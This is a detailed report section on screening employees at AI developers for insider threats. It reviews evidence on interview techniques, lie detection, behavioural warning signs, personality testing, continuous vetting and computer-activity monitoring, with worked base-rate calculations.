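Independent researchers have tried to replicate few of these experiments, and one attempt failed. The original study asked ferry passengers to lie or tell the truth about their travel plans and found that truth-tellers mentioned more specific times. *The first direct replication on using verbal credibility assessment* followed the same procedure and found no difference, although its sample was smaller than ideal. The failure matters for insider screening because the passengers were describing their intentions, which are also what a screener most wants to know.

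### Holding back evidence

Strategic use of evidence is a method for interviewers who already have some evidence. They ask the person for a full account, then ask questions that cover the evidence without revealing it, and disclose it only at the end or piece by piece. A guilty person who doesn't know about the evidence may deny something it proves. An innocent person has less reason to avoid the subject and will often mention it unprompted.

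In the best-known test, 82 Swedish police trainees each interviewed a mock suspect who was either guilty or innocent of stealing a wallet. Trainees who had learned the method judged 85 percent of suspects correctly, compared with 56 percent for those who had not. In a later mock-theft study with 195 participants, interviewers who revealed increasingly precise evidence in steps also got strong signs of deception from guilty suspects.

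*A meta-analytic review of the timing for disclosing evidence when interviewing suspects* (2021) confirmed that guilty suspects contradict the evidence more often than innocent ones. Guilty suspects also did so more when interviewers disclosed the evidence late or gradually rather than at the start. But the review found signs that small studies had inflated some of the effects, so the direction of the result is more reliable than a figure like 85 percent.

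Google could have used the method in its December 2023 interview with Ding. The investigator could have asked where Ding had worked that week and whether anyone else had used his badge, before mentioning that the badge had been scanned at the office while he was in China. A false answer would have given the investigator a reason to look further, even without proof of theft.

The method works only if the employer has evidence, so it is of little use for asking 5,000 people whether they have ever considered stealing. It is better suited to the interview at the end of vetting. Suppose a register lists an applicant as director of a robotics firm. The interviewer could ask about all current and past business roles, then about any companies the applicant helped to found, and only then show the entry. An applicant who leaves out the role may have forgotten a firm that never traded, so the interviewer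 should ask for an explanation before drawing a conclusion. *Disclosing Evidence in Investigative Interviews* (2025), a briefing for police, recommends training interviewers to adapt the method to the situation rather than follow a fixed script.

### The airport trial

The most encouraging result for interviews comes from airports. British psychologists Thomas Ormerod and Coral Dando developed a conversation of about three minutes called controlled cognitive engagement. The security agent first puts the passenger at ease with neutral talk. The agent then asks an open question to draw out a claim, and a follow-up question about something the passenger ought to know if the claim is true. Bower, in *Right questions could help spot devious air passengers*, gives the example of asking someone who claims to have studied at Oxford how to get from the railway station to the university. The agent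 repeats these two steps about three times, watching for people who become vaguer or say less.

The researchers randomly assigned 79 of 162 agents at major European airports to two weeks of training in the method. The others kept to the standard interview, asking scripted questions and looking for nervousness and other suspicious behaviour. Over eight months, 204 volunteers tried to pass through with a false background, which they had a week to prepare. Each received about $95, and twice that for fooling the agent. The agents met about one mock passenger for every 1,000 real ones.

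Agents using the new method detected 66 percent of the mock passengers, compared with less than 5 percent for agents using the standard interview, according to *Finding a needle in a haystack*, the published account of the trial. Both groups flagged less than 1 percent of real passengers. Nobody checked how many of the flagged passengers were lying, but the share of honest passengers wrongly flagged was almost certainly below 1 percent too.

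At these rates, and assuming a false-positive rate of 0.5 percent, the interview would catch 3 or 4 of the 5 malicious insiders among the example company's 5,000 staff. It would also flag about 25 innocent people, compared with 799 for the test assumed earlier. About 12 percent of the people flagged would be malicious insiders, instead of 0.5 percent.

The method probably would not do as well at finding disloyal staff, because every mock passenger was lying about his or her background, which is what the follow-up questions tested. An engineer who plans to copy model weights really did study at the university on the CV and does know how the training code works. Nobody can devise a knowledge question that only a loyal employee could answer. The method could still test particular claims, such as "I stopped advising that start-up last year", by asking who took over the work and how the handover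 went.

The trial is more relevant to fraudulent hires, because they invent a personal history. An applicant who says he grew up in Ohio and worked at a bank in Columbus should be able to describe his commute there.

Mark Frank, a psychologist at the University at Buffalo, told Bower that the volunteers faced no arrest or disgrace, so they may have shown fewer signs of nervousness than real offenders. This could have put the standard interview at a disadvantage. Ormerod and Dando (2015), who developed the method, stated in slides for a security workshop that they marketed it through their own company.

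Honest passengers did not seem to mind the questions. Dando and Ormerod (2020), in *Aviation security by consent*, surveyed 120 of them at Heathrow, half from each type of interview. Those who had the new interview spoke about 203 words on average, compared with 26 in the other, yet they rated the experience as more enjoyable and no less acceptable. Staff may react differently to an employer who questions them about foreign contacts, since it is harder to change employers than airlines.

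### Coached answers

Coaching weakens any method that depends on surprise. If an employer asks everyone the same unexpected questions, applicants will soon find them online. The airport agents avoided this by basing each question on the passenger's last answer, and they caught most of the mock passengers, who had a week to prepare.

Applicants in video interviews may also have help while they answer. *North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that investigators had infiltrated a fraud cell that used AI in job interviews. A chatbot can describe the route from Oxford station as well as a former student can, so unexpected questions are probably much more useful face to face. Record checks are harder to defeat by coaching, because a rehearsed answer about a degree doesn't change the university's records.

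### Written integrity tests

Some employers give applicants a written questionnaire, called an integrity test, to predict dishonest or disruptive behaviour at work. Overt tests ask directly about theft, for example whether most employees steal and whether the applicant ever has. Personality-based tests ask about traits such as dependability and self-control, without making the purpose obvious.

Chad Van Iddekinge and colleagues reviewed 104 studies of integrity tests in 2012. After correction for measurement error, scores had a correlation of 0.15 with job performance and 0.32 with counterproductive behaviour, which includes theft, absence and rule-breaking. The correlation with counterproductive behaviour was 0.42 when employees reported their own misconduct, but only 0.15 when researchers used company records. The higher figure may partly reflect candour, since someone who admits to misconduct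 on one questionnaire is likely to admit it on another. For job performance, studies by test publishers found a correlation of 0.27 and studies by others found 0.12.

A correlation of 0.15 is weak. If half of all staff eventually broke a rule, a correlation this size would mean that roughly 57 or 58 percent of the lower-scoring half did so, compared with 42 or 43 percent of the higher-scoring half. Such scores could help a shop that loses stock to hundreds of employees, but an AI developer wants to find perhaps one person in 1,000. Ordinary misconduct also may not have the same causes as espionage, and a disciplined agent of a foreign service might score very well on dependability.

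Applicants can also fake their answers. In a 2000 meta-analysis, George Alliger and Stephen Dwight found that people could raise their scores when researchers coached them or told them to fake, and that overt tests were easier to fake than personality-based ones. These experiments don't measure how many real applicants fake their answers. But a person planning to steal model weights has a strong reason to do so, and could easily guess the right answer to a question like "Is it ever acceptable to take company property?"

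### Hiring interviews and lie detection

In a structured hiring interview, every applicant answers the same job-related questions, and interviewers score the answers on a fixed scale. In a 2022 review, Paul Sackett and colleagues estimated that structured interview scores have a correlation of 0.42 with later job performance, the highest of any common selection method, compared with 0.19 for unstructured interviews. These correlations don't show that interviews also screen for honesty, as employers may assume, because an employee who steals may still do the job well.

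A structured interview asks every applicant the same questions, which makes comparisons fair but lies harder to expose, because people can prepare their answers. At the airports, Dando and Ormerod saw frequent flyers answer the standard questions before the agent had finished asking them. To test a claim, an interviewer has to follow up on what the person has just said, so each interview will be different.

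An employer that wants both a hiring interview and a vetting interview should hold them separately, with different interviewers. The hiring panel would score ability, and a trained vetting interviewer would ask about gaps and contradictions in the records. The vetting interviewer could still follow fixed rules about which topics to cover and which contradictions need an explanation. Any follow-up questions would depend on what the employer had found in the records, and the outcome would depend on whether it could confirm the applicant's explanation.

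## Behavioural indicators, from facial cues to workplace warning signs

A behavioural indicator is any observable act, event or manner that someone takes as a sign of deception or rising risk. Security staff use the term for both a nervous glance and unpaid debts. Even after checking an applicant's records, an interviewer may be tempted to judge the applicant's face and voice.

Demeanour is how a person looks, moves and sounds over a few minutes, and it is supposed to reveal a lie as the person tells it. Workplace warning signs build up over months or years and need not involve a lie. An employee can be openly furious with a manager, for example. Good evidence that one kind of indicator is reliable would not show that the other is.

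### Gaze, fidgeting and voice

People all over the world, including police officers, believe that liars avoid eye contact, shift in their seats and touch their faces. *I Told You So! Verbal cue beliefs are associated with truth detection* (2026) contrasts these beliefs with a 2003 meta-analysis by Bella DePaulo and colleagues, which covered 158 cues in 120 studies. Nearly 75 percent of the cues had no relationship with lying.

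Only three of the body-language cues in *To freeze or not to freeze* differed reliably between liars and truth-tellers. Liars raised their chins more (by 0.25 standard deviations), fidgeted more (0.16) and made fewer of the gestures that accompany speech (0.14). Looking away and shifting posture did not reliably distinguish the two groups.

If the measurements form bell curves of equal width, chin-raising alone has an accuracy index of about 0.57, barely better than chance. Combining all three cues would raise it to about 0.59 if they are independent, which is slightly worse than the poor test in the National Research Council's calculations.

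Even these small differences may be overstated. Luke (2019), in *Lessons From Pinocchio*, used simulations to show how the published figures could have been inflated. A small study can find a large difference by chance, and journals are more likely to publish it than a study that finds nothing, so the average published result is too high. *Research on Non-verbal Signs of Lies and Deceit* adds that the people who score the recordings have a lot of freedom to decide what counts as a cue. It concludes that nobody can detect deceit by watching how people behave.

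Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether liars hesitate more than truth-tellers. Listeners associate "um" and "uh" with lying, and in one simulated police interview the liars did say them more often. But *Cues to Lying May be Deceptive* also cites similar experiments in which liars said them less often than truth-tellers, or about as often. Interviewers trained on studies with conflicting results would therefore draw different conclusions from the same hesitation.

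A real average difference can also be useless for judging one person. Liars' voices tend to be slightly higher, but some people have naturally high voices. An interviewer would need to know how an applicant sounds when truthfully answering an equally uncomfortable question, and usually has no recording of that.

Judging demeanour is also unfair to some honest people. Autistic adults are more likely to look away and fidget while telling the truth, so observers may wrongly take them for liars, as *The Brunswik Lens Model* points out. Repeating the interview would not help, because they would probably behave the same way again.

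### Behaviour detection at US airports

The US government has tried screening by demeanour on a large scale. In the 2007 fiscal year the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs airport security, introduced a programme at 42 airports in which officers watched passengers for signs of stress, fear or deception. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in *Aviation Security* (2013) that by 2012 the programme had about 3,000 officers at 176 airports and had cost about $900 million.

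Officers worked in pairs and learned a list of 94 signs. They gave passengers points for signs that stood out from what was normal at that checkpoint. The TSA said assessing an average passenger took less than 30 seconds. A passenger who reached a set number of points had to go through a search and a casual conversation, which took 13 minutes on average. If the points rose further, or the officers found something like a forged document, they called the police.

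Over two years at 49 airports, officers picked out about 61,000 passengers and referred about 8,700 of them to the police, who arrested 365, or 0.6 percent of those picked out. The recorded reasons for arrest included drugs, outstanding warrants and false documents. TSA officials told GAO that other agencies rarely, if ever, let them know how later investigations turned out, so they could not say whether the programme had ever found a terrorist.

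Drug arrests are poor evidence that the method finds terrorists, just as admissions of minor security breaches are poor evidence that polygraphs find spies. A 2008 study for the Defense Department, which GAO cites, made the same objection and found no scientific evidence for inferring people's intentions from visible signs of fear or nervousness.

The results also depended on the officer. Referral rates ranged from 0 to 26 passengers per 160 hours of work, and at least 76 of the 2,199 officers had no part in any referral for two years. The auditors interviewed 25 officers, and 21 said that officers could interpret some of the signs differently.

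The programme's defenders could point to a 2011 government study, which found that officers using the signs were between 4 and 52 times as likely to identify a high-risk passenger as officers choosing people at random, depending on how the study defined high risk. But the officers knew which passengers they had chosen at random and may have searched them less carefully. Those passengers also started with few or no points, so they seldom reached the threshold for calling the police, and only the police could make an arrest. At one airport, the selection wasn't truly random, because officers chose passengers by calling out whatever number came to mind.

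The Department of Homeland Security, the TSA's parent department, rejected GAO's advice to limit funding and called its statistical analysis misleading. GAO replied that it had repeated the study's analysis and obtained essentially the same results. It objected mainly to the data and how the researchers had collected them.

A 2010 study of a similar programme in another country suggests that officers may have been responding to passengers' physical attributes. Security staff were more likely to question passengers chosen for their behaviour than passengers chosen at random, but the difference disappeared when the comparison group had similar physical attributes. The researchers attributed the original result mainly to profiling.

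The TSA later shortened its list to 36 signs, including how a person swallows and how wide their eyes are open, and cited 178 sources as evidence. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) found that only 3 of the 178 provided valid evidence for the signs they were cited for, and that 28 of the 36 signs had no valid evidence. Most of the sources were news articles, opinion pieces, presentations and screenshots of medical websites.

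GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) reports that the TSA ended the stand-alone programme and abolished the officers' post in early fiscal 2018, though some screeners still use behaviour detection, mostly alongside dog teams. A lack of valid evidence does not prove that every sign is worthless, but in the European airport trial described in the previous section, agents who looked for nervousness and other suspicious behaviour caught fewer than 5 percent of the mock passengers.

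### Software that claims to detect lies

Software might detect patterns that people miss when they read faces. To build such a tool, researchers collect recordings of people they know were lying or telling the truth. The software converts each recording into measurements, such as the height of the eyebrows, the pitch of the voice or the number of words. It then searches for the combination that best separates liars from truth-tellers, and the researchers test that combination on recordings they held back.

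When a study takes many measurements of few people, some measurements will match the labels by luck. If a program tests 500 measurements that have nothing to do with lying, about 25 will pass the usual test of statistical significance. Holding back some recordings for testing guards against this, but only if the researchers use them once. If they try several models and report the one that does best on the held-back recordings, luck can again affect the result. That may have happened in the eye-tracking study by Celniak and colleagues, who tried three types of classifier.

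Recordings held back for testing usually come from the same experiment as the training recordings, with the same room, camera, type of lie and kind of volunteer. A model can do well on them by learning features of that experiment. Weather data improved predictions at Sberbank, for example, though the weather is not evidence that an employee has leaked a document. A model trained on students lying about a mock theft may fail on engineers answering questions in their second language about foreign contacts.

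The psychologist Leanne ten Brinke and her colleagues studied people making emotional public appeals, some of whom were lying to hide a murder. A raised eyebrow, a smile, fewer words and tentative phrases such as "I guess" together predicted with 90 percent accuracy whether someone was telling the truth. When she tried the cues on new cases, they did not appear to work, according to UBC Magazine's *Why spotting a liar can be harder than you think* (2025).

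Large language models can judge a transcript without training on known liars, so a company doesn't need a labelled dataset to train them. It still needs to measure their errors on the people it will screen. In the *OrgForge-IT* benchmark, language models with the same overall score had very different false-positive rates. That benchmark tested whether they could spot suspicious activity in company data, not whether they could tell if someone was lying.

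Researchers are still pursuing automated detection, and the review *Lie Detection* says that machine-learning methods "hold some promise". In November 2026, however, *Effects of deception on pupils, blinks, fixations, and response times* still started from the premise that reliable methods have yet to be developed. Its participants tried to hide or misrepresent a playing card in front of a real person, which is closer to a conversation than looking at a screen but still very different from a security interview.

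### The Pentagon's polygraph modernisation

Sternstein (2026) reports in *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?* that, as of July 2026, the US Department of Defense was preparing AI tools to estimate trustworthiness from text, voices and faces, for possible use in its vetting. She cites declassified slides and earlier official statements. Lawyers, scientists and AI auditors told her that such analysis lacked scientific support and would compound errors.

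The responsible agency, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, replied on 30 September that active research for its "Modernizing Polygraph" project did not include generative AI, large language models, the coding of facial movements, or the analysis of voices or very brief expressions. It said it would keep watching these technologies in case they became useful.

The statement does not entirely rule out software that judges what people say. The slides also described other types of AI model that would scan spoken and written language for "deceptive speech", which Sternstein noted the agency did not address. An AI developer therefore cannot cite the Pentagon as a precedent for screening faces or voices, and it has no published error rates for the Pentagon's text analysis.

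### The critical path

Workplace warning signs have a more plausible basis, because many known offenders were visibly in trouble before they acted. In *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks* (2015), the psychologist Eric Shaw and his colleague Laura Sellers organised such signs into a sequence called the critical path. They built it from case reports and earlier studies of spies, saboteurs and violent employees.

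The path starts with predispositions, the characteristics or experiences a person brings to the job. They include a disorder that affects judgement, trouble getting on with people, a history of breaking rules, and ties to hostile groups. In one study of 24 convicted American spies, 20 had difficulties with alcohol.

Personal, professional or financial stressors then put pressure on these weaknesses. Thomas Dolce, a civilian employee of the US Army, did most of his spying soon after his mother's sudden death, during the three years when his wife was dying of cancer. In a 2010 study, 78 percent of insiders had at least one bad experience at work, such as a poor performance review, before contacting a foreign government.

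Concerning behaviours come next, and other people can see them. Someone may argue with colleagues, stop turning up on time, break security rules or fail to report foreign travel. In one study, 80 percent of the offenders had already come to their organisation's attention for such behaviour.

The last step before the harmful act is a bad response from the employer, who may ignore the problem or make it worse by humiliating the employee. Shaw and Sellers describe a chief information officer who lost his job for spying on executives' messages and hacked the company several years later. He said his motive was the rude and angry way security staff had treated him.

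According to the model, risk grows as these factors accumulate, roughly in this order, but good management can stop a person's progression at any point. Preparations for the act can also be visible. In a study of insider attacks on financial companies' systems, other people, mostly colleagues, had specific information about the plan in 31 percent of cases.

Other researchers have found more than one path to an insider attack. *Developing a conceptual model for insider threat* examined 99 attacks in Britain by interviewing investigators, managers and colleagues who had known the insider. Its types of insider include show-offs, addicts and career criminals as well as disgruntled employees. Cases at AI developers also vary. ByteDance alleged that its intern had a grievance, whereas Linwei Ding began stealing from Google while a start-up was courting him.

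### Why case studies cannot give a false-positive rate

Nearly all of this evidence comes from looking back at the behaviour of known offenders. It can show how many caught offenders had a warning sign, but not how many honest employees had the same sign, because nobody studied them.

Suppose that 60 percent of offenders were preparing to resign when they stole files, and that 10 percent of other staff prepare to resign in any given year. If one employee in 1,000 is an offender, the example company has 5 offenders among its 5,000 staff. Three of them would be preparing to resign, along with about 500 innocent employees, so the sign's predictive value is 3 in 503, or 0.6 percent.

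The case studies don't include the 10 percent figure, which is the share of other staff who show the sign. The table varies this share and keeps the 60 percent fixed.

| Share of other staff with the sign | Innocent people with the sign | Chance that a person with the sign is an offender |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 5.7% |
| 10% | 500 | 0.6% |
| 30% | 1,499 | 0.2% |
| 60% | 2,997 | 0.1% |

A researcher who studied only offenders would report the same 60 percent in all four rows. In the last row the sign is worthless, because offenders and honest staff are equally likely to show it.

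That could be true of some of the figures above. Perhaps 78 percent of honest employees also have a poor review, a stressful project or a quarrel with a colleague over a similar period. The 2010 study found that the share of insiders with a bad experience at work rose to 92 percent by the time they handed over secrets. This may mean that stress pushes people from talking to a foreign government to spying for it. But the 92 percent figure also covers a longer period, in which anyone would have more bad experiences.

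Hindsight adds to the problem. After an arrest, investigators interview old classmates and read years of messages, and a remark that seemed ordinary at the time looks like a clue. If they searched an honest colleague's life as thoroughly, they would probably find drinking, debts or an angry email too.

Researchers could reduce both problems by comparing each offender with several honest colleagues in similar jobs. They would use the same kinds of records for everyone, and the people scoring the signs would not know who had offended. This would give a rough false-positive rate, but it would still miss offenders who were never caught. Recording the signs first and following everyone for years would be better, but a company with five offenders would learn very little from its own staff.

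Shaw and Sellers write that the ability to predict who will do harm is "not well established" and that only a small minority of people with the predispositions ever act. They intend the model mainly for assessing employees who have already caused concern, and for deciding which cases to investigate first. They also suggest scoring each factor and adding up the scores.

Combining signs would help if they were independent. If three independent signs were each present in 60 percent of offenders and 10 percent of other staff, then on average about one offender and five innocent people at the example company would have all three. About 18 percent of those flagged would be guilty, and the company would miss the other four offenders.

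In practice, these signs are correlated, like the software indicators discussed earlier. A divorce can cause debt, heavy drinking and lateness within a few months, so well over five innocent people would show all three signs.

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory tried a more careful way of combining signs, with help from human resources staff. Its model is a Bayesian belief network, which uses linked probabilities to update an estimate of risk as new observations come in. It can account for signs that tend to occur together, but if its designers have to guess how common a sign is among honest staff, the estimate depends on that guess.

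### Screening for "dark" personality traits

An employer might try to detect predispositions with a psychological test before anything has gone wrong. The traits that come up most often are the Dark Triad of narcissism (self-importance and a need for admiration), psychopathy (impulsiveness and lack of empathy) and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others).

The US Department of Defense asked its personnel security researchers whether it should test all applicants for such traits. For *An Evaluation of the Utility of Expanding Psychological Screening*, Baweja, McGrath and colleagues (2019) reviewed the research and interviewed nine specialists. They concluded that predispositions are related to insider attacks but that screening applicants on a large scale would be premature.

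Much of the research consists of case studies, and many of the psychological assessments took place after the offence. The relationships are also likely to be small on average. If 30 percent of offenders scored in the top tenth on a dark-trait test, three times the share of other staff, a high scorer at the example company would have only a 0.3 percent chance of being an offender.

Applicants can also fake their answers, as they can on integrity tests. Baweja and colleagues cite research suggesting that 24 to 50 percent of job applicants deliberately distort their answers. They recommend using the scales that some questionnaires include to detect this.

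One alternative relies on a clinician's judgement instead of the applicant's own answers, but the interview and scoring take 3 to 3.5 hours per person. Assessing all 5,000 staff at the example company would take about nine clinicians a year (15,000 to 17,500 hours). Assessing only the 500 people with access to model weights would take one clinician about a year.

All nine specialists favoured expanding psychological screening to more, but not all, applicants. Baweja and colleagues recommend starting with the highest-risk jobs and assessing people during employment when there is a specific reason. The Department of Energy already gives annual psychological examinations to some people who work with or guard nuclear material. Those examinations also look for conditions that could cause an accident, so their usefulness does not depend entirely on predicting theft.

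AI developers have a weak case for testing personality. Researchers' descriptions of Machiavellianism include "ambitious" and "charming", which could apply to many successful employees. A company might reject talented, honest applicants for years without learning whether the test had kept out a thief.

### Dissent, foreign ties and illness

Lists of warning signs tend to grow, because each new offender has characteristics that someone can add. Shaw and Sellers include travel to or from areas associated with an adversary, even for study, family visits or official duties. Their examples include Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba and had spent childhood summers with family in Puerto Rico, which is US territory, and a university year in Madrid.

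If 40 percent of the example company's staff had studied, worked or had family abroad, a rule like this would put 2,000 people under suspicion. It would also distract from conduct the employer can check. Ding's undeclared post at a Beijing start-up, for example, was a conflict of interest whatever his nationality. The case of Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist suspected of spying for China but never charged with it, shows the risk of starting from a person's background.

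Illness raises a similar problem. The critical path lists anxiety and depression, which are common, among the conditions that may affect judgement. Baweja and colleagues warn that employees may avoid treatment if they believe they could lose their access because of a diagnosis. The company would then have more untreated illness among its staff and know less about it. In 2017 the US government narrowed the mental health questions on its security clearance form to a few serious conditions, hospital stays and court-ordered treatment, based on research into which conditions affect how well people protect secrets.

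Dissent is the most awkward warning sign for an AI developer. A researcher who repeatedly tells managers that a model is unsafe, complains when they ignore the warning and argues with colleagues about it will look disgruntled on almost any checklist. The manager who reports the grievance may also be its target. If objecting to a safety decision leads to a security review, other researchers will keep quiet about problems the company needs to know about.

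Software could make this worse. An article in Small Wars Journal (2025) proposes tracking employees' communications, including on social media, to detect stress and analyse sentiment. Such a tool would have the weaknesses of both automated text analysis and the warning signs. It would also be poor at distinguishing anger at an employer from anger about a risk the employer is taking. Employment and discrimination law, covered in a later section, may forbid some of these uses.

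### Offering help and reviewing access

A sign that is wrong more than 99 times in 100 cannot justify an accusation, but it can justify an action that does little harm when the sign is wrong. Investigating all 500 innocent people in the worked example for 40 hours each would take 20,000 hours. A private conversation and a check of each person's access might take an hour and a half per person, or 750 hours in total, and some would welcome the conversation.

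| Sign | Common innocent explanation | Proportionate response |
|---|---|---|
| Grievance | The complaint is justified | Have someone other than the manager hear it |
| Financial strain | Divorce, illness or a partner's lost job | Offer confidential advice or a salary advance |
| Rule-breaking | The rule is unclear or gets in the way of work | Explain or fix the rule, and look into serious or repeated breaches |
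| Undisclosed contact or outside work | The employee didn't know it had to be declared | Ask for a declaration and check it against records |
| Impending resignation | A better job, or a move | Reduce access to what the handover requires |

Undisclosed outside work, unlike the other signs, may itself break a rule, and the employer can establish whether it happened. The employer can therefore ask about a company registered in an employee's name without first estimating the chance that the employee is a thief.

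Employees can accept access reviews most easily when the same events trigger them for everyone. A company could check permissions whenever someone changes teams, loses a role or gives notice, so that a check implies no suspicion of the individual. The case of Chelsea Manning, who passed a huge number of classified files to WikiLeaks in 2010, shows the need for such reviews. According to Shaw and Sellers, the US Army took away Manning's weapon after a demotion and a violent episode but left her access to classified systems unchanged. A review prompted by a resignation can still come too late, because someone who plans to take files can copy them before giving notice.

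Colleagues often notice that something is wrong but say nothing, partly because they fear damaging a person's career. They may be more willing to tell the employer if the usual result is support. This requires keeping the support service separate from the security team, because staff who suspect that a counsellor reports to investigators will stay away. The only exception should be a narrow, published one for specific evidence of planned harm.

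## Continuous monitoring of records and computer activity

An employee who copies files to a personal account usually leaves a trace in the company's logs. Monitoring looks for acts like this, and for events such as an arrest or a bankruptcy, so it does not depend on catching a lie. It can also detect conduct that begins years after hiring, which no test at hiring can do.

Continuous vetting means repeated automated checks of criminal, financial and other records, mostly about a person's life outside work. User-activity monitoring means recording and analysing what staff do on the organisation's own systems.

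### Record checks in the US clearance system

The US government used to reinvestigate security clearance holders at fixed intervals. In 2017, these were about six years for top secret access and ten for secret, according to Jones, in *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*, a post on a job board for people with clearances. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which does most of the government's vetting, retired these reinvestigations at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions. It now relies on continuous vetting, which already covered about 4.18 million employees and contractors in fiscal year 2025, according to DCSA's *Personnel Vetting* (2025).

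According to ODNI, the office of the US director of national intelligence, software compares each person's details with government databases on finances, law enforcement, terrorism, foreign travel and clearances, and with commercial databases of civil, criminal and tax records. The checks also draw on credit reports and earlier background investigations. When a check produces an alert, staff at the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) decide whether it is valid and worth pursuing, then gather the facts, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and Continuous Vetting*.

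In 2021 DCSA's director, William Lietzau, described two successes to reporters (Federal Times, *All DoD security clearance holders are now subject to continuous vetting*, 2021). One alert revealed that an employee was wanted for attempted murder and assault, five and a half years before the employee's next reinvestigation was due. Another, three days after an employee was enrolled, revealed that the person was under investigation for ties to a terrorist organisation. Both cases were serious, but DCSA chose which ones to describe, and Lietzau did not say that either employee had stolen secrets.

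DCSA estimates that it now learns of problem behaviour three years earlier on average in high-risk jobs, and seven years earlier in moderate-risk ones. The figures come from the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* for the last quarter of 2025, published by the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees vetting reform across the government. The three-year figure is about what we would expect from the review schedule alone, since an event at a random point in a six-year cycle would wait three years on average for the next review. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how much harm the earlier warnings prevented.

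The council also counted about 1.13 new actionable alerts per quarter for every 100 people enrolled. At that rate, the example company would get about 226 alerts a year about its 5,000 staff. Even if each of its 5 malicious insiders set off one alert, about 98 percent of the alerts would concern other people. Most of those alerts might accurately report a debt or an arrest, but they would have little to do with stealing model weights.

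Published alert counts are hard to compare. In *Personnel Vetting*, testimony to Congress from the Government Accountability Office, Czyz (2026) reported that alerts needing review rose from about 30,000 a quarter in fiscal 2023 to over 100,000 in the spring of 2025. Jones measured the bars of an official chart and estimated that alerts peaked near 125,000 that summer, then fell to about 50,000 a quarter, with no official explanation. Yet in *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting*, Jamison (2026) reported that the Department of Homeland Security alone handled more than 500,000 alerts in one quarter of 2026. The department presumably counts raw matches that the government-wide figure leaves out. It rated 92 percent of its alerts low risk, 6 percent medium and 2 percent high, and took an average of 13 days to review each one.

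Even minor alerts take work to resolve. In the spring of 2026, pending follow-up cases prompted by alerts rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics*. A security executive at the contractor MANTECH complained that unresolved alerts had kept some employees from moving to new positions, Jamison reported. By then the government had enrolled 78 percent of the people it vets, but the council rated its own progress on managing risk as "poor", partly because improvements to continuous vetting were late.

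Continuous vetting can find only what someone has entered in a database that the employer is allowed to search. Linwei Ding's undeclared job at a Beijing start-up, for example, probably would not have shown up in an American court record or credit report.

Continuous monitoring can miss even arrests. Rap Back, an FBI service, reports new arrests of people whose fingerprints it holds. In March 2026, DCSA was still phasing it in for contractors, starting with those whose prints had been on file since May 2018, according to the minutes of a government advisory committee (NISPPAC, 2026). A private AI developer would see less than DCSA because it cannot search the government's terrorism or travel databases.

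### From logs to alerts

User-activity monitoring tracks harmful acts more directly, because stealing a file or corrupting an experiment usually involves the company's computers. The software collects logs of file access, logins, downloads, emails, web uploads, code changes and badge swipes. It then has to match these logs to individuals, which takes some effort when an engineer uses a laptop, several accounts and shared servers.

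Next, the software builds a baseline, a description of what is normal for a person or a role. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence for Insider Threat* (Baweja, Barr and Murphy, 2025) reviews such systems for nuclear sites, which learn normal patterns of movement, building access, network use and communication, then flag large departures from them. A personal baseline works best for someone with steady habits. It doesn't help with a new employee, who has no history, and if someone has been copying files since the first week, the copying becomes part of the baseline. Comparing people with colleagues in the same role avoids both problems, but the company needs enough people doing similar work.

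The software then scores each departure. A simple score is the number of standard deviations above the average:

Score = (today's amount − average amount) / standard deviation

If an engineer downloads an average of 20 gigabytes a day, with a standard deviation of 5, a 40-gigabyte day scores 4 because it is four standard deviations above the average. If daily amounts followed a bell curve, a score above 3.1 would occur by chance on about one day in 1,000.

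Software can combine several scores, for example by adding points for a large download, an unfamiliar destination and a recent resignation. These signals can share an innocent cause. Two records that contradict each other, such as the locations of Ding's laptop and badge, may be better evidence than two unusual totals.

If the combined score passes a threshold, an analyst receives an alert with the records that contributed to the score. The analyst might check whether the transfer belonged to an approved project, then close the alert or pass it on for investigation.

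### Why AI researchers are hard to model

AI researchers routinely move large files. Suppose a researcher moves 1 gigabyte on nine days out of ten and 1,000 gigabytes on the tenth, when saving a model or fetching a dataset. The average is about 101 gigabytes and the standard deviation about 300, so the 1,000-gigabyte days are 3.0 standard deviations above the average. Software with a threshold of 3.1 would not flag them, and it would also miss the theft of 900 gigabytes. Lowering the threshold to 2.9 would flag this researcher's ordinary work 25 times in a 250-day year. With 200 such researchers, the software would raise 5,000 false alerts a year.

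Working hours at AI developers are irregular. A training run can last for weeks and fail at three in the morning, and an employee who logs in to fix it behaves much like one who wants to avoid witnesses. Projects also change often, so a baseline of normal activity set in the spring may be out of date by the autumn.

Experimental code may have no precedent to compare it with, and some of it looks alarming but has a legitimate purpose. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers deliberately train misbehaving models to test whether their safeguards catch them. Logs of that work could closely resemble logs of sabotage.

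AI agents make it even harder to establish a baseline of normal activity. Delaney and colleagues expect that models used to automate research will need extensive access to code, training systems and computing power. If an agent works under a researcher's account, the logs may show the researcher opening thousands of files overnight. The company can reduce this confusion by giving each agent its own account, linked to the person responsible for it.

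### Detection studies and planted offenders

Testing a detector requires logs from a workplace where the offenders are known, and very few such logs exist. Baweja and colleagues warn in their 2025 report that evaluators must therefore use substitute measures that may not predict real performance.

The best-known substitute is the CERT dataset from Carnegie Mellon University. It simulates an organisation's logins, emails, web visits, file copies and use of removable drives, with some malicious insiders among the staff. Version 4.2 has 1,000 users, 70 of them malicious. Version 6.2 has 4,000 users, 5 of them malicious, which is close to the base rate assumed for the example company.

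In 2017 Aaron Tuor and colleagues trained neural networks on version 6.2 of this data to learn each user's normal activity, so that unusual days would score highly. With their best model, harmful events had an average anomaly score at about the 95.5th percentile. If an insider at the example company scored at that percentile, about 225 of the 5,000 staff would score higher on the same day, and an analyst working down the list would have to review all of them first.

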